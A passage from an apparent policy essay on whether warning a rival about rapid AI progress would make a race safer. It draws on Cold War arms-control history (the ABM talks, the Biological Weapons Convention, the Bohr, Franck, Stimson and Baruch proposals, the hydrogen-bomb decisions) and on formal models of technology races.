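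The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Chinese leaders might trust the current president and still fear the next one, or fear what overwhelming power would do to the current one. In the earlier worked example, even if China is sure that today's American government is peaceful, it will attack if it puts the chance of that government turning aggressive above 0.71. But Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by political change inside a country can also open the way to arms control.

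Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure about several things. Suppose that Chinese leaders see a 0.9 chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 0.9 chance that the United States is on track to get one if it is possible, and a 0.9 chance that the United States would then use it against them. The combined chance of all three is 0.73, just above the threshold at which China attacks. If American reassurances lower the chance of hostile use only slightly, to 0.85, the combined chance falls to 0.69 and China waits.

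A warning makes this harder, because the rival learns from it that the United States is on track. If the warning raised that 0.9 to certainty, American reassurances would have to bring the chance of hostile use below 0.79, rather than below 0.88 without the warning. Patell and Guest notice a similar problem with some of their own proposals. For instance, stricter oversight of secret weapons designed with AI might reassure China about how the Americans would use them, but would also lead it to expect such weapons.

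One proposal is to combine several modest measures, because none would be convincing alone. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. The US president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could claim more say over any first strike. These measures might be enough, since China doesn't have to be certain of American goodwill. However, the case for them is weakest when the American lead looks most decisive.

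The warning may also be some evidence of good intentions. A state that hoped to surprise its rival would lose something by giving it time to prepare. But an aggressive state that feared sabotage might send a reassuring message too, and Washington would give up almost nothing by repeating what METR and Anthropic have already published. Regular briefings would be harder to fake, because a government bent on domination would want to stop them before the decisive stage, and the rival would notice if they stopped.

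### Openness can help an attacker

Even when two governments both want restraint, each has to check that the other is keeping its word. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own side attack or outbuild the country they are inspecting. If any access sufficient to catch cheating would also reveal too much, there will be no deal, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

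In their model, if inspection revealed only whether a country was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They would allow enough inspection to make cheating obvious. On this account, the other information that inspection reveals does more to prevent agreements than distrust does.

Iraq shows how this can go wrong. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the agency that ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

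States have had more success limiting things they can count from a distance. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Britain also opposed inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

AI acceleration would be hard to verify, which makes it more like the aircraft factories than the battleships. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence because they expect that building one would take enormous data centres that are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones, though they concede that more efficient algorithms could change this. The acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and the same chips can both serve customers and run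 experiments. An inspector would have to look at experiments, code and the use of compute to learn how much of the research AI was doing, and this is close to what Anthropic removed from METR's report. Disclosing which data centres the work depended on would also show a rival which ones to attack.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways around this. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile coming out was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that reports only whether each side is complying. METR already does something similar at Anthropic, but Beijing would have to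 trust whoever did that job for both countries.

### McNamara's argument to Kosygin

American officials made the argument from shared danger to the Soviet Union in 1967. Both countries were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. According to the State Department, Robert McNamara, President Johnson's defense secretary, argued that the Soviets would respond to a large American system by building enough extra missiles to overwhelm it, so the Americans would spend billions for nothing. The same reasoning applied to a Soviet system. That June he called the arms race an "insane road" (National Security Archive, 2021).

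Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and on 23 June he asked McNamara to explain all this over lunch. Kosygin was not persuaded. According to a State Department summary (Read 1967, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*), he blamed world tension much more on offensive weapons than on defences. He was shocked that McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, which he considered a commercial approach to the problem. McNamara and Johnson told him they wanted to limit offensive weapons too. Two days later, Kosygin still objected that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defences, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also said the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

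In a letter from Moscow that August, an American diplomat reported the private view of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone because the large audience had inhibited him (National Security Archive, 1967). The lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished. Dobrynin added that Soviet diplomats had trouble defending an agreement at home because opponents could raise technical objections that the diplomats couldn't answer. A Chinese diplomat who brought home an American warning about AI would have the same trouble, which is a good reason to include Chinese scientists and military officers in the briefing.

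American actions also weakened the message. Johnson told Kosygin that he had held back from fully developing ABMs so that the two countries could talk. But on 2 August, Rostow (1967) reported in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that McNamara had already drafted a speech announcing a limited system. The system was officially meant to defend against China, but according to the memo it would also significantly protect American missiles from a Soviet attack. McNamara gave the speech in September.

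Less than five years after Glassboro, in May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited each country to two ABM sites, a limit they later reduced to one. The United States was still fighting in Vietnam and had mined North Vietnam's main harbour that same month, so an end to the wars that Kosygin had wanted to settle first doesn't explain the change.

The balance of forces had changed much more. In 1967 the Soviet Union had far fewer ICBMs than the United States, so a freeze would have left it behind, but by 1972 it had more. The two governments also signed an interim agreement freezing their numbers of missile launchers, which partly answered Kosygin's complaint about offensive weapons.

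The United States also had a new ABM program to trade. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how Nixon's Defense Department proposed Safeguard, a system of twelve ABM sites, and hoped to exploit America's lead in electronics and computing. In August 1969 the first phase survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. Defense officials concluded that Congress would not pay for the whole system soon, so they backed a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level. When the Americans proposed tight limits in April 1970, the Soviets immediately accepted them in principle.

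Satellites made the bargain possible, because each side could watch for new sites without admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use them to explain why these talks succeeded when the 1964 talks on a freeze had failed. Satellites are a weaker explanation for what changed after 1967, since both countries were already using them by then.

It is hard to tell how much McNamara's argument contributed. Maurer notes that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed, and even some American supporters of the treaty wanted a temporary advantage more than lasting stability. The lunch at Glassboro may have given Soviet officials who favoured a deal an argument to use later. But the deal came only after the Soviets had caught up, the Americans had a programme to bargain with, and each side could check the other's compliance. Meanwhile the race went on, and in 1970 the United States began to deploy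 missiles that carried several warheads each, partly to get past Soviet defences, the sort of reaction McNamara had predicted.

If Beijing responded to a warning about AI the way Moscow responded to McNamara, it would first try to catch up and negotiate afterwards. A five-year delay would also matter more, because if AI keeps improving at twice its old pace, it would make ten years' worth of progress in that time.

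### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. American officials had concluded that the weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and that a poorer country might one day copy them cheaply. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections.

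The Soviets then secretly expanded their own programme. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

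Nixon meant what he said, and the United States did destroy its stocks. But Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it and had assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. The defensive research that Nixon allowed would have looked much like weapons research to outsiders.

Disbelief may not have been the main cause of the Soviet build-up. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent Soviet biologist, persuaded the leadership that new methods of altering genes could produce better weapons and that the country was falling behind in the field. Like Korolev with his satellite, he wanted the state to fund his project. People who thought as he did saw American restraint as an opportunity, and the treaty gave them little reason to fear discovery.

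The missile defence treaty held up better because large radars are hard to hide. American satellites spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted that it violated the treaty. An American promise to stop using AI to speed up AI research would be closer to Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons, since work inside laboratories had no such visible sign. Chinese officials who saw the same data centres running at full power would have good reason to suspect that the research was continuing inside them.

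## What the nuclear secrecy debates of 1944 to 1953 show

American and British officials argued for eight years about whether to approach the Soviet Union before the next nuclear weapon existed. Supporters and opponents both predicted how Stalin would respond, and historians can now compare some of those predictions with Soviet archives and memoirs. They can't check the most important prediction, how he would respond to an early approach, because no government made one. The offer Stalin refused in 1946 came after Hiroshima, and nobody asked him about the hydrogen bomb.

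### Bohr's question for Stalin

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr fled the German occupation in 1943 and learned in England how far the Anglo-American bomb project had advanced. He gave the project some technical help but cared more about what would happen after the war. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down and an arms race to begin, and he thought bombs would soon become much easier to make. In a July 1944 memorandum, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that without an agreement on control, a "perpetual menace" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

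Bohr wanted an envoy with President Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin, without explaining how to build a bomb. By March 1945 Bohr thought it would be enough to ask what each government would do if the known possibilities of atomic physics became real on a scale that called for exceptional measures. The question would reveal very little, and the answer might show whether the other side was interested in control.

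Bohr's plan depended on timing. If the Americans waited until their preparations were far advanced, he wrote, the offer might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. If they made the offer early and as friends, he thought an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once everyone had considered what refusal would mean. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, quoted these passages in a 1964 talk that Meade (2023) published in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

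Churchill met Bohr for half an hour on 16 May 1944, after making him wait five weeks. According to johnw, in *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, Bohr's son Aage recalled that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys" and had no interest in approaching the Soviets. Six days later, in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), Bohr tried to repair the damage. He hinted that bomb material was proving easier to produce than expected, which would matter in any future competition, but he never named the Soviet Union.

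Roosevelt was friendlier when he saw Bohr in August, but in September he sided with Churchill. Their secret note that month (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*) rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private talk with Stalin and no public announcement. They had also decided without the Americans who had studied the question most closely. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, complained about this a few days later in a memorandum (Atomic Archive, 1944, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*). He thought the president had considered the matter "only part way through".

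Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so Bohr's envoy would have revealed almost nothing new about it. But the envoy could have told him that the Americans were willing to share control, which the spies had no way to report.

The possible benefit is much harder to judge. In November 1945 the Soviet government sent a physicist who worked for the secret police to see Bohr with a list of technical questions. *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (Cold War International History Project, 1994) prints Beria's report to Stalin on the visit. Bohr answered in general terms and handed over a copy of the Smyth report. Beria evidently wanted Bohr's knowledge and not his diplomacy, though by then the Soviet crash programme was three months old.

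Oppenheimer admired Bohr's plan but said he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that offered "any shred of hope" for it. He added that Bohr meant to change the situation in which Stalin would be deciding, so Stalin's conduct in the actual situation could not show whether the plan would have worked. His logic is right, but it makes the plan impossible to refute. David Holloway, who knows the Soviet records well, concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Stalin himself is the obstacle in every attempt to imagine a different course after the war.

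### The Franck Report

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The report predicted that, without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It estimated that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

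The Franck Report opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan whether or not international control was possible. It argued that control would require the Soviets to trust the United States, and that few would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. The report suggested showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If a race was inevitable, the report favored delaying it, because the United States would have a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until someone demonstrated the bomb, it argued, other countries would join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork".

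These arguments lead to different policies. An explosion on a barren island would prove that the bomb worked as surely as one over a city, so anyone who mainly wanted to delay the race should have opposed both. Releasing a startling AI model would likewise end any doubt that had been holding a rival back.

The forecasts were good. The Soviet crash programme began two weeks after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet bomb exploded four years later. General Groves had expected the Soviets to need much longer, partly because he thought the United States and Britain could control most of the world's uranium. The committee pointed out that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land probably had some uranium of its own.

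The Franck Report was wrong about the guesswork, since it was written without knowledge of Fuchs's spying. It was probably also wrong that "only lack of mutual trust" stood in the way of an agreement. According to a second-hand account, Stalin told his atomic managers in August 1945 that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. If so, he would have wanted his own bomb even if the United States had behaved more considerately.

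Oppenheimer and three other scientists on a government panel saw no practical alternative to using the bomb on Japan, but they recommended that the United States first discuss the weapon's future with its allies. On 21 June 1945, a high-level committee agreed that these discussions should include the Soviet Union. The only result was a vague remark Truman made to Stalin at Potsdam.

### Stimson's change of mind

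Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had supervised the bomb project and talked with Truman at Potsdam about whether sharing the bomb with a police state could be safe. By September he had decided that requiring the Soviets to grant their citizens more freedom before sharing it would only cause resentment. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) warned that if the United States and Britain kept the bomb to themselves, the Soviets would begin a secret arms race "of a rather desperate character", and that they might already have started.

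Stimson proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly, after consulting Britain. It would offer to stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock up its existing bombs if all three countries agreed not to use any bomb unless all three consented. Stimson did not want to begin at the United Nations because he thought the Soviets would not take proposals from small countries seriously.

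Henry Stimson admitted that approaching the Soviets about the bomb was a gamble on their good faith and might help them get it a little sooner. But he cared less about whether they needed four years or twenty than about whether they would be willing partners when they had it. He feared that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make them more suspicious and spur them to greater efforts.

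The cabinet discussed this on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), six of those present simply agreed with him, including Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, led the opposition. He asked whether the United States would give everything and get nothing, and recalled how it had scrapped much of its navy after the previous war and then slept until the Japanese attacked. The attorney general wanted to "carry a big stick". Others wanted to wait six months.

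Vinson attacked a proposal Stimson had not made. Truman had to point out that nobody was thinking of giving away industrial knowledge. Patterson later noted in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson's recommendations did not include revealing how to make a bomb. The confusion spread to the press, which reported a plan to give the Soviets the secret. A president who wanted to warn China about AI would face the same problem, because opponents could easily describe the warning as a gift of American technology.

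In a memorandum kept among Truman's papers, Acheson argued that secrecy was futile and dangerous because the theory was widely known. Truman partly agreed. In a message to Congress on 3 October, he said that foreign research could catch up with American theory in time. Time's *International Heads Up* reported this as meaning that there was no lasting secret to keep. But Truman planned to consult Britain and Canada first, and a few days later he told reporters that the United States would not share its production methods. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that refusal in a digest.

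James Byrnes, the secretary of state, opposed an early approach. A State Department record shows he had begged Stimson not to recommend discussing international consultation. Later in October, according to another State Department record, he said control would depend on free inspection at all times. American representatives could hardly get around Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected access in the Soviet Union to be worse.

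Stimson's proposal could not have prevented the race, because Stalin had ordered the crash programme three weeks before Stimson wrote. His warning about the bomb on the hip was sounder. When Byrnes met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London that September, Molotov asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes joked that he might pull one out if Molotov kept stalling. The conference broke down, and from then on the Soviets made a point of showing that the American monopoly did not frighten them. This suggests that Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a means of pressure, though it does not prove that he would have accepted Stimson's terms.

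### The plans of 1946

In March 1946, consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, produced the first detailed scheme for controlling atomic energy. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) for a committee under Acheson, and it is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants thought inspection alone was certain to fail, because a country producing atomic power has to take most of the steps towards a bomb. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants, leaving only harmless work to individual countries. Inspectors would then not have to guess the purpose of a dangerous plant run by a country, because any such plant would be a violation. The authority would spread its plants among the major powers, so a country that seized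 those on its territory would alarm everyone and still need perhaps a year to build bombs.

The report also planned for the United States to disclose its secrets in stages, giving up at each stage only those the authority needed next. The United States would first reveal enough theory for other governments to negotiate sensibly, then hand over production methods as the authority took over each activity, and withhold the details of weapons until late in the process. Bohr was disappointed because the scheme did not make openness its main aim.

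Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made the terms harsher. In his speech to the United Nations on 14 June, he demanded that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment that no state could veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with enforcement measures to follow only after it took effect, and rejected any change to the veto.

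The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviets were not building their own. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two bombs over and under a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

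The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by Holloway, draws on documents from Stalin's files, which show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely. In October one of their scientific advisers, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The concession was partly for show, because Stalin and Molotov wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and Holloway sees no sign that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

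Molotov called the Baruch plan a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly. That was propaganda, but it fairly described how the plan would have worked for its first few years. At the end of 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his.

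Gromyko's remark is the best evidence that no American offer in 1946 would have worked. But he was describing Stalin after the Americans had used two bombs, when Beria was building mines and reactors. In 1944 Stalin would have had much less to give up, only Kurchatov's small laboratory, though he could also have agreed in public and kept the laboratory.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. American aircraft picked up the fallout, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Soviet news agency replied that the noise had come from construction blasting, and that the country had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947. Stalin probably learned from Truman's announcement that the Americans could detect a test from far outside Soviet territory.

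The news alarmed the United States, which was still ahead. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called for "a quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, or Super. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to set off the fusion of light atoms, and designers can make the explosion larger by adding more fuel.

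The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. All eight members at the meeting opposed it. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only full tests could show whether a design worked (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six members wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They doubted that building it would deter the Soviets from building one, and they hoped an American example of restraint would limit the scale of war. They argued that if the Soviets did build and use a Super, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs and do comparable damage.

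The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to make a conditional offer. He would announce that starting such a programme was wrong and invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. The pledge would not need inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a foreign test.

The committee also worked out how Truman could explain the bomb's danger in a public statement without helping a foreign designer. He could name deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the main fuel, describe the destruction the bomb would cause and explain that nobody could develop it without testing it. He could leave out how to ignite the fuel and the part that tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen, would probably play.

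Truman did not take this advice. He kept the debate so secret that George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the defense secretary for seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice. That day he announced that the AEC would continue its work on the hydrogen bomb.

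McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, described that meeting in *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb*, a 1982 essay in the New York Review of Books. He thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, since no president could have survived renouncing the weapon and then watching the Soviets test one. Bundy also found that neither Oppenheimer nor James Conant, his main ally on the committee, ever gave a solid reason to expect the Soviets to follow an American example. But nobody had told Truman about a third option, offering Stalin a ban on thermonuclear tests. Such a ban would have allowed research on paper and kept inspectors out of the Soviet Union, while making it very hard for either side to be sure it had a working weapon.

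Herbert York, who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the United States could safely have waited until the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device. It would still have had time to build its own before the Soviets had a useful number, and it had far more atomic bombs in the meantime. Bundy accepted the technical argument but did not accept that any president could have acted on it.

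A test ban might have been harder to write than Bundy suggests. The advisory committee itself supported work on "boosters", atomic bombs that contain a little fusion fuel to make them more efficient. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in August 1953, got most of its energy from splitting atoms. Its designers could have called it a large booster, and the two governments would have had to argue from fallout samples about whether the test broke the ban.

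### What the Soviets were doing

The Soviet programme was further along than Truman's advisers knew. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas about the hydrogen bomb, and in June 1948 the Soviet government ordered a study of whether one was possible. The physicist Andrei Sakharov joined the theoretical group that year and soon proposed a bomb with alternating layers of heavy and light fuel. The government ordered the development of weapons on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement.

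These dates weaken the case for unconditional renunciation. Stalin was funding hydrogen bomb research when the United States had no crash programme, so Soviet work would already have been under way even if the United States had held back in 1949. But his order to build the weapon came after Truman's, and Truman's announcement is a likely reason for its timing. Another likely reason is the successful Soviet atomic test of August 1949, which freed scientists for new work.

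Sakharov later became the best-known Soviet dissident and a campaigner for disarmament. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he wrote that he thought Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and would not have given it up even if the United States had held back. They would have seen American restraint either as a trap to avoid or as stupidity or weakness to exploit, and would have kept building in both cases.

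Sakharov's testimony is the strongest against the advisory committee's hopes. He knew the programme from inside and had no wish to excuse the arms race. But in 1949 he was a junior scientist with no part in political decisions, and he was guessing how two other men would have reacted. His argument is also a stronger objection to unconditional restraint than to Fermi and Rabi's offer. Even a suspicious Stalin could have accepted a test ban, since he would have lost nothing by waiting to see whether the Americans tested. He might still have refused, because a ban would have preserved the American advantage in atomic bombs.

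### The test of November 1952

Physicists at Los Alamos found a workable design for a very large hydrogen bomb in 1951, and the AEC planned to test a version of it, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. A State Department disarmament panel, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bundy as secretary, proposed postponing the test. Bush, another member, urged Acheson to delay it because the presidential election was on 4 November and Bush thought it wrong to bind the next president to such a step. The panel also wanted to propose that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union test a hydrogen bomb.

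The panel predicted that the Mike test would make the Soviets try harder to build such a weapon, because they would know that it worked. It also thought they might learn from the fallout how it worked. The panel thought a ban would be unusually easy to check. It was much less sure that the Soviets would agree, but saw little risk in asking. To make the offer, though, the United States would have had to reveal, or at least strongly hint, that it was nearly ready to test.

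Officials rejected postponement in October. Robert Lovett, the defense secretary, said they should forget the idea and destroy any papers about it. Truman would have preferred a date after the election, and an AEC commissioner flew to the Pacific to see whether a delay was practical. A delay would have risked weeks of bad weather, so the test went ahead on time. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and destroyed the island where the Mike device stood.

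The panel was right that the test would spur the Soviets. On 2 December Beria wrote to Kurchatov that he had received information about such American experiments, and told him to get Soviet scientists to put all their strength into finishing their own bomb. The fallout helped them less than the panel feared. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow to look for traces of Mike, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Soviet designers worked out an equivalent of the American design only in 1954 and tested it in November 1955. York thinks they would probably have taken much longer if Mike had not spurred them by showing that a far more powerful kind of bomb was possible.

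Bush told a government hearing in 1954 that the test had ruled out the only kind of agreement he thought possible with the Soviets. Bundy also believed that a chance had been missed, though as the panel's secretary he was hardly neutral. In *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), the historian Barton Bernstein was more doubtful that an agreement would have followed, even if asking would have been worthwhile.

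The 1952 proposal had an advantage over the others that nobody could have foreseen, because the offer could still have been open when Stalin died on 5 March 1953. His successors arrested Beria in June, and Sakharov's judgement of Stalin and Beria does not settle how the new leaders would have responded. A year after Stalin's death the new premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that another world war would mean the end of world civilisation, which Stalin had never admitted. His colleagues made him retract it within weeks, and by then both countries had tested thermonuclear weapons.

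## When information makes a race safer or more dangerous: the formal models

In a formal model, an economist can change what the rivals know and keep everything else the same. We can't do this with history, for example to see what would have happened if the American president had been franker in 1945. Several formal models of AI races reach different conclusions about whether openness makes a race safer. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about exactly what the rivals learn and how much a small lead is worth.

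### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

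A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff also just below s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore better for the follower whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader anticipates this, so it chooses the highest safety that gives the follower no reason to overtake, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

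With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with an advantage of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If its advantage is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

To compare degrees of openness, Armstrong and colleagues let luck set each team's capability anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A team that gives up all its safety adds only 1 to its score, so when the maximum is large, capability matters more than recklessness. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

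| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 4 | Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 8% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 42% |

Both teams are careful when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. In the middle column, a team that lowered its safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning, and so its expected payoff, by 0.0025. But the added danger would lower that payoff by about 0.005, because the team already has an even chance of winning. Once teams know their own capability, a weak one realises that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. When all capabilities are public, even a strong team takes risks if it sees another strong team close behind.

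Armstrong and colleagues present this as an information hazard. They note an exception, shown in the last column. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves, though still less safe than teams that know nothing.

Neither Washington nor Beijing can choose to know nothing, because each already knows a good deal about its own companies and something about the other's. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two rows. A warning would move the two governments only part of the way from one row to the other, because the sender reveals its own capability without learning the receiver's.

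### When luck can decide the race

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. Their players are two states. If one state's score is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50.

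Openness can now make the race safer or more dangerous. Rivals who discover that they are far apart take more care, because the laggard would gain little by cutting corners and the leader has no need to, while rivals who discover that they are close cut corners to get in front. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

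The reason is that each kind of race becomes safer at a different rate as luck matters more. States that know they are evenly matched take terrible risks when a tiny lead decides the race, but stop once a tiny lead gives little advantage. States that know only their own position adjust more slowly. A weak state can't tell whether its rival is also weak or so strong that the race is already lost, so it keeps gambling.

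At a decisiveness of 6, which is not extreme, a state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins about 65% of the time. Openness can therefore do harm even when a tiny lead is far from enough to guarantee a win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's life and high once states know which route leads to success. They therefore recommend openness for new fields and private knowledge for the final stages of a race. In 2023 they warned against hype about AI and cited experts who thought transformative systems were decades away. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 makes it harder to treat AI as a new field.

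A warning could itself make the race seem more decisive. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead today may grow into a large one, and officials who believe this will value small advantages more. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners merely because it believes its rival sees the race as decisive. Chinese officials would learn from an American briefing how Washington sees the race.

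The paper illustrates its results with four historical cases. The United States raced over the missile gap, when secrecy hid a large gap in capability, and after Sputnik, when a small gap was public. Most states stay out of nuclear races that they would clearly lose, and South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model rather loosely. South Africa was far behind the nuclear powers, which makes it an odd example of a small gap. The United States responded to the missile gap mainly by building missiles, whereas the model is about states that sacrifice safety.

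In the model, capabilities are fixed and a state chooses only how careful to be. If Chinese officials learned that they were much further behind than they had thought, the model predicts that Chinese developers would be more careful. It cannot predict whether Beijing would also double the budget, and a rival's large lead could push China past the threshold for a preventive attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out both budgets and a state's decision to disclose.

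In the model, each state takes less care if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, which seems realistic for AI, than if only the winner's can. This is because a state's own caution then protects it only partly, and some of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

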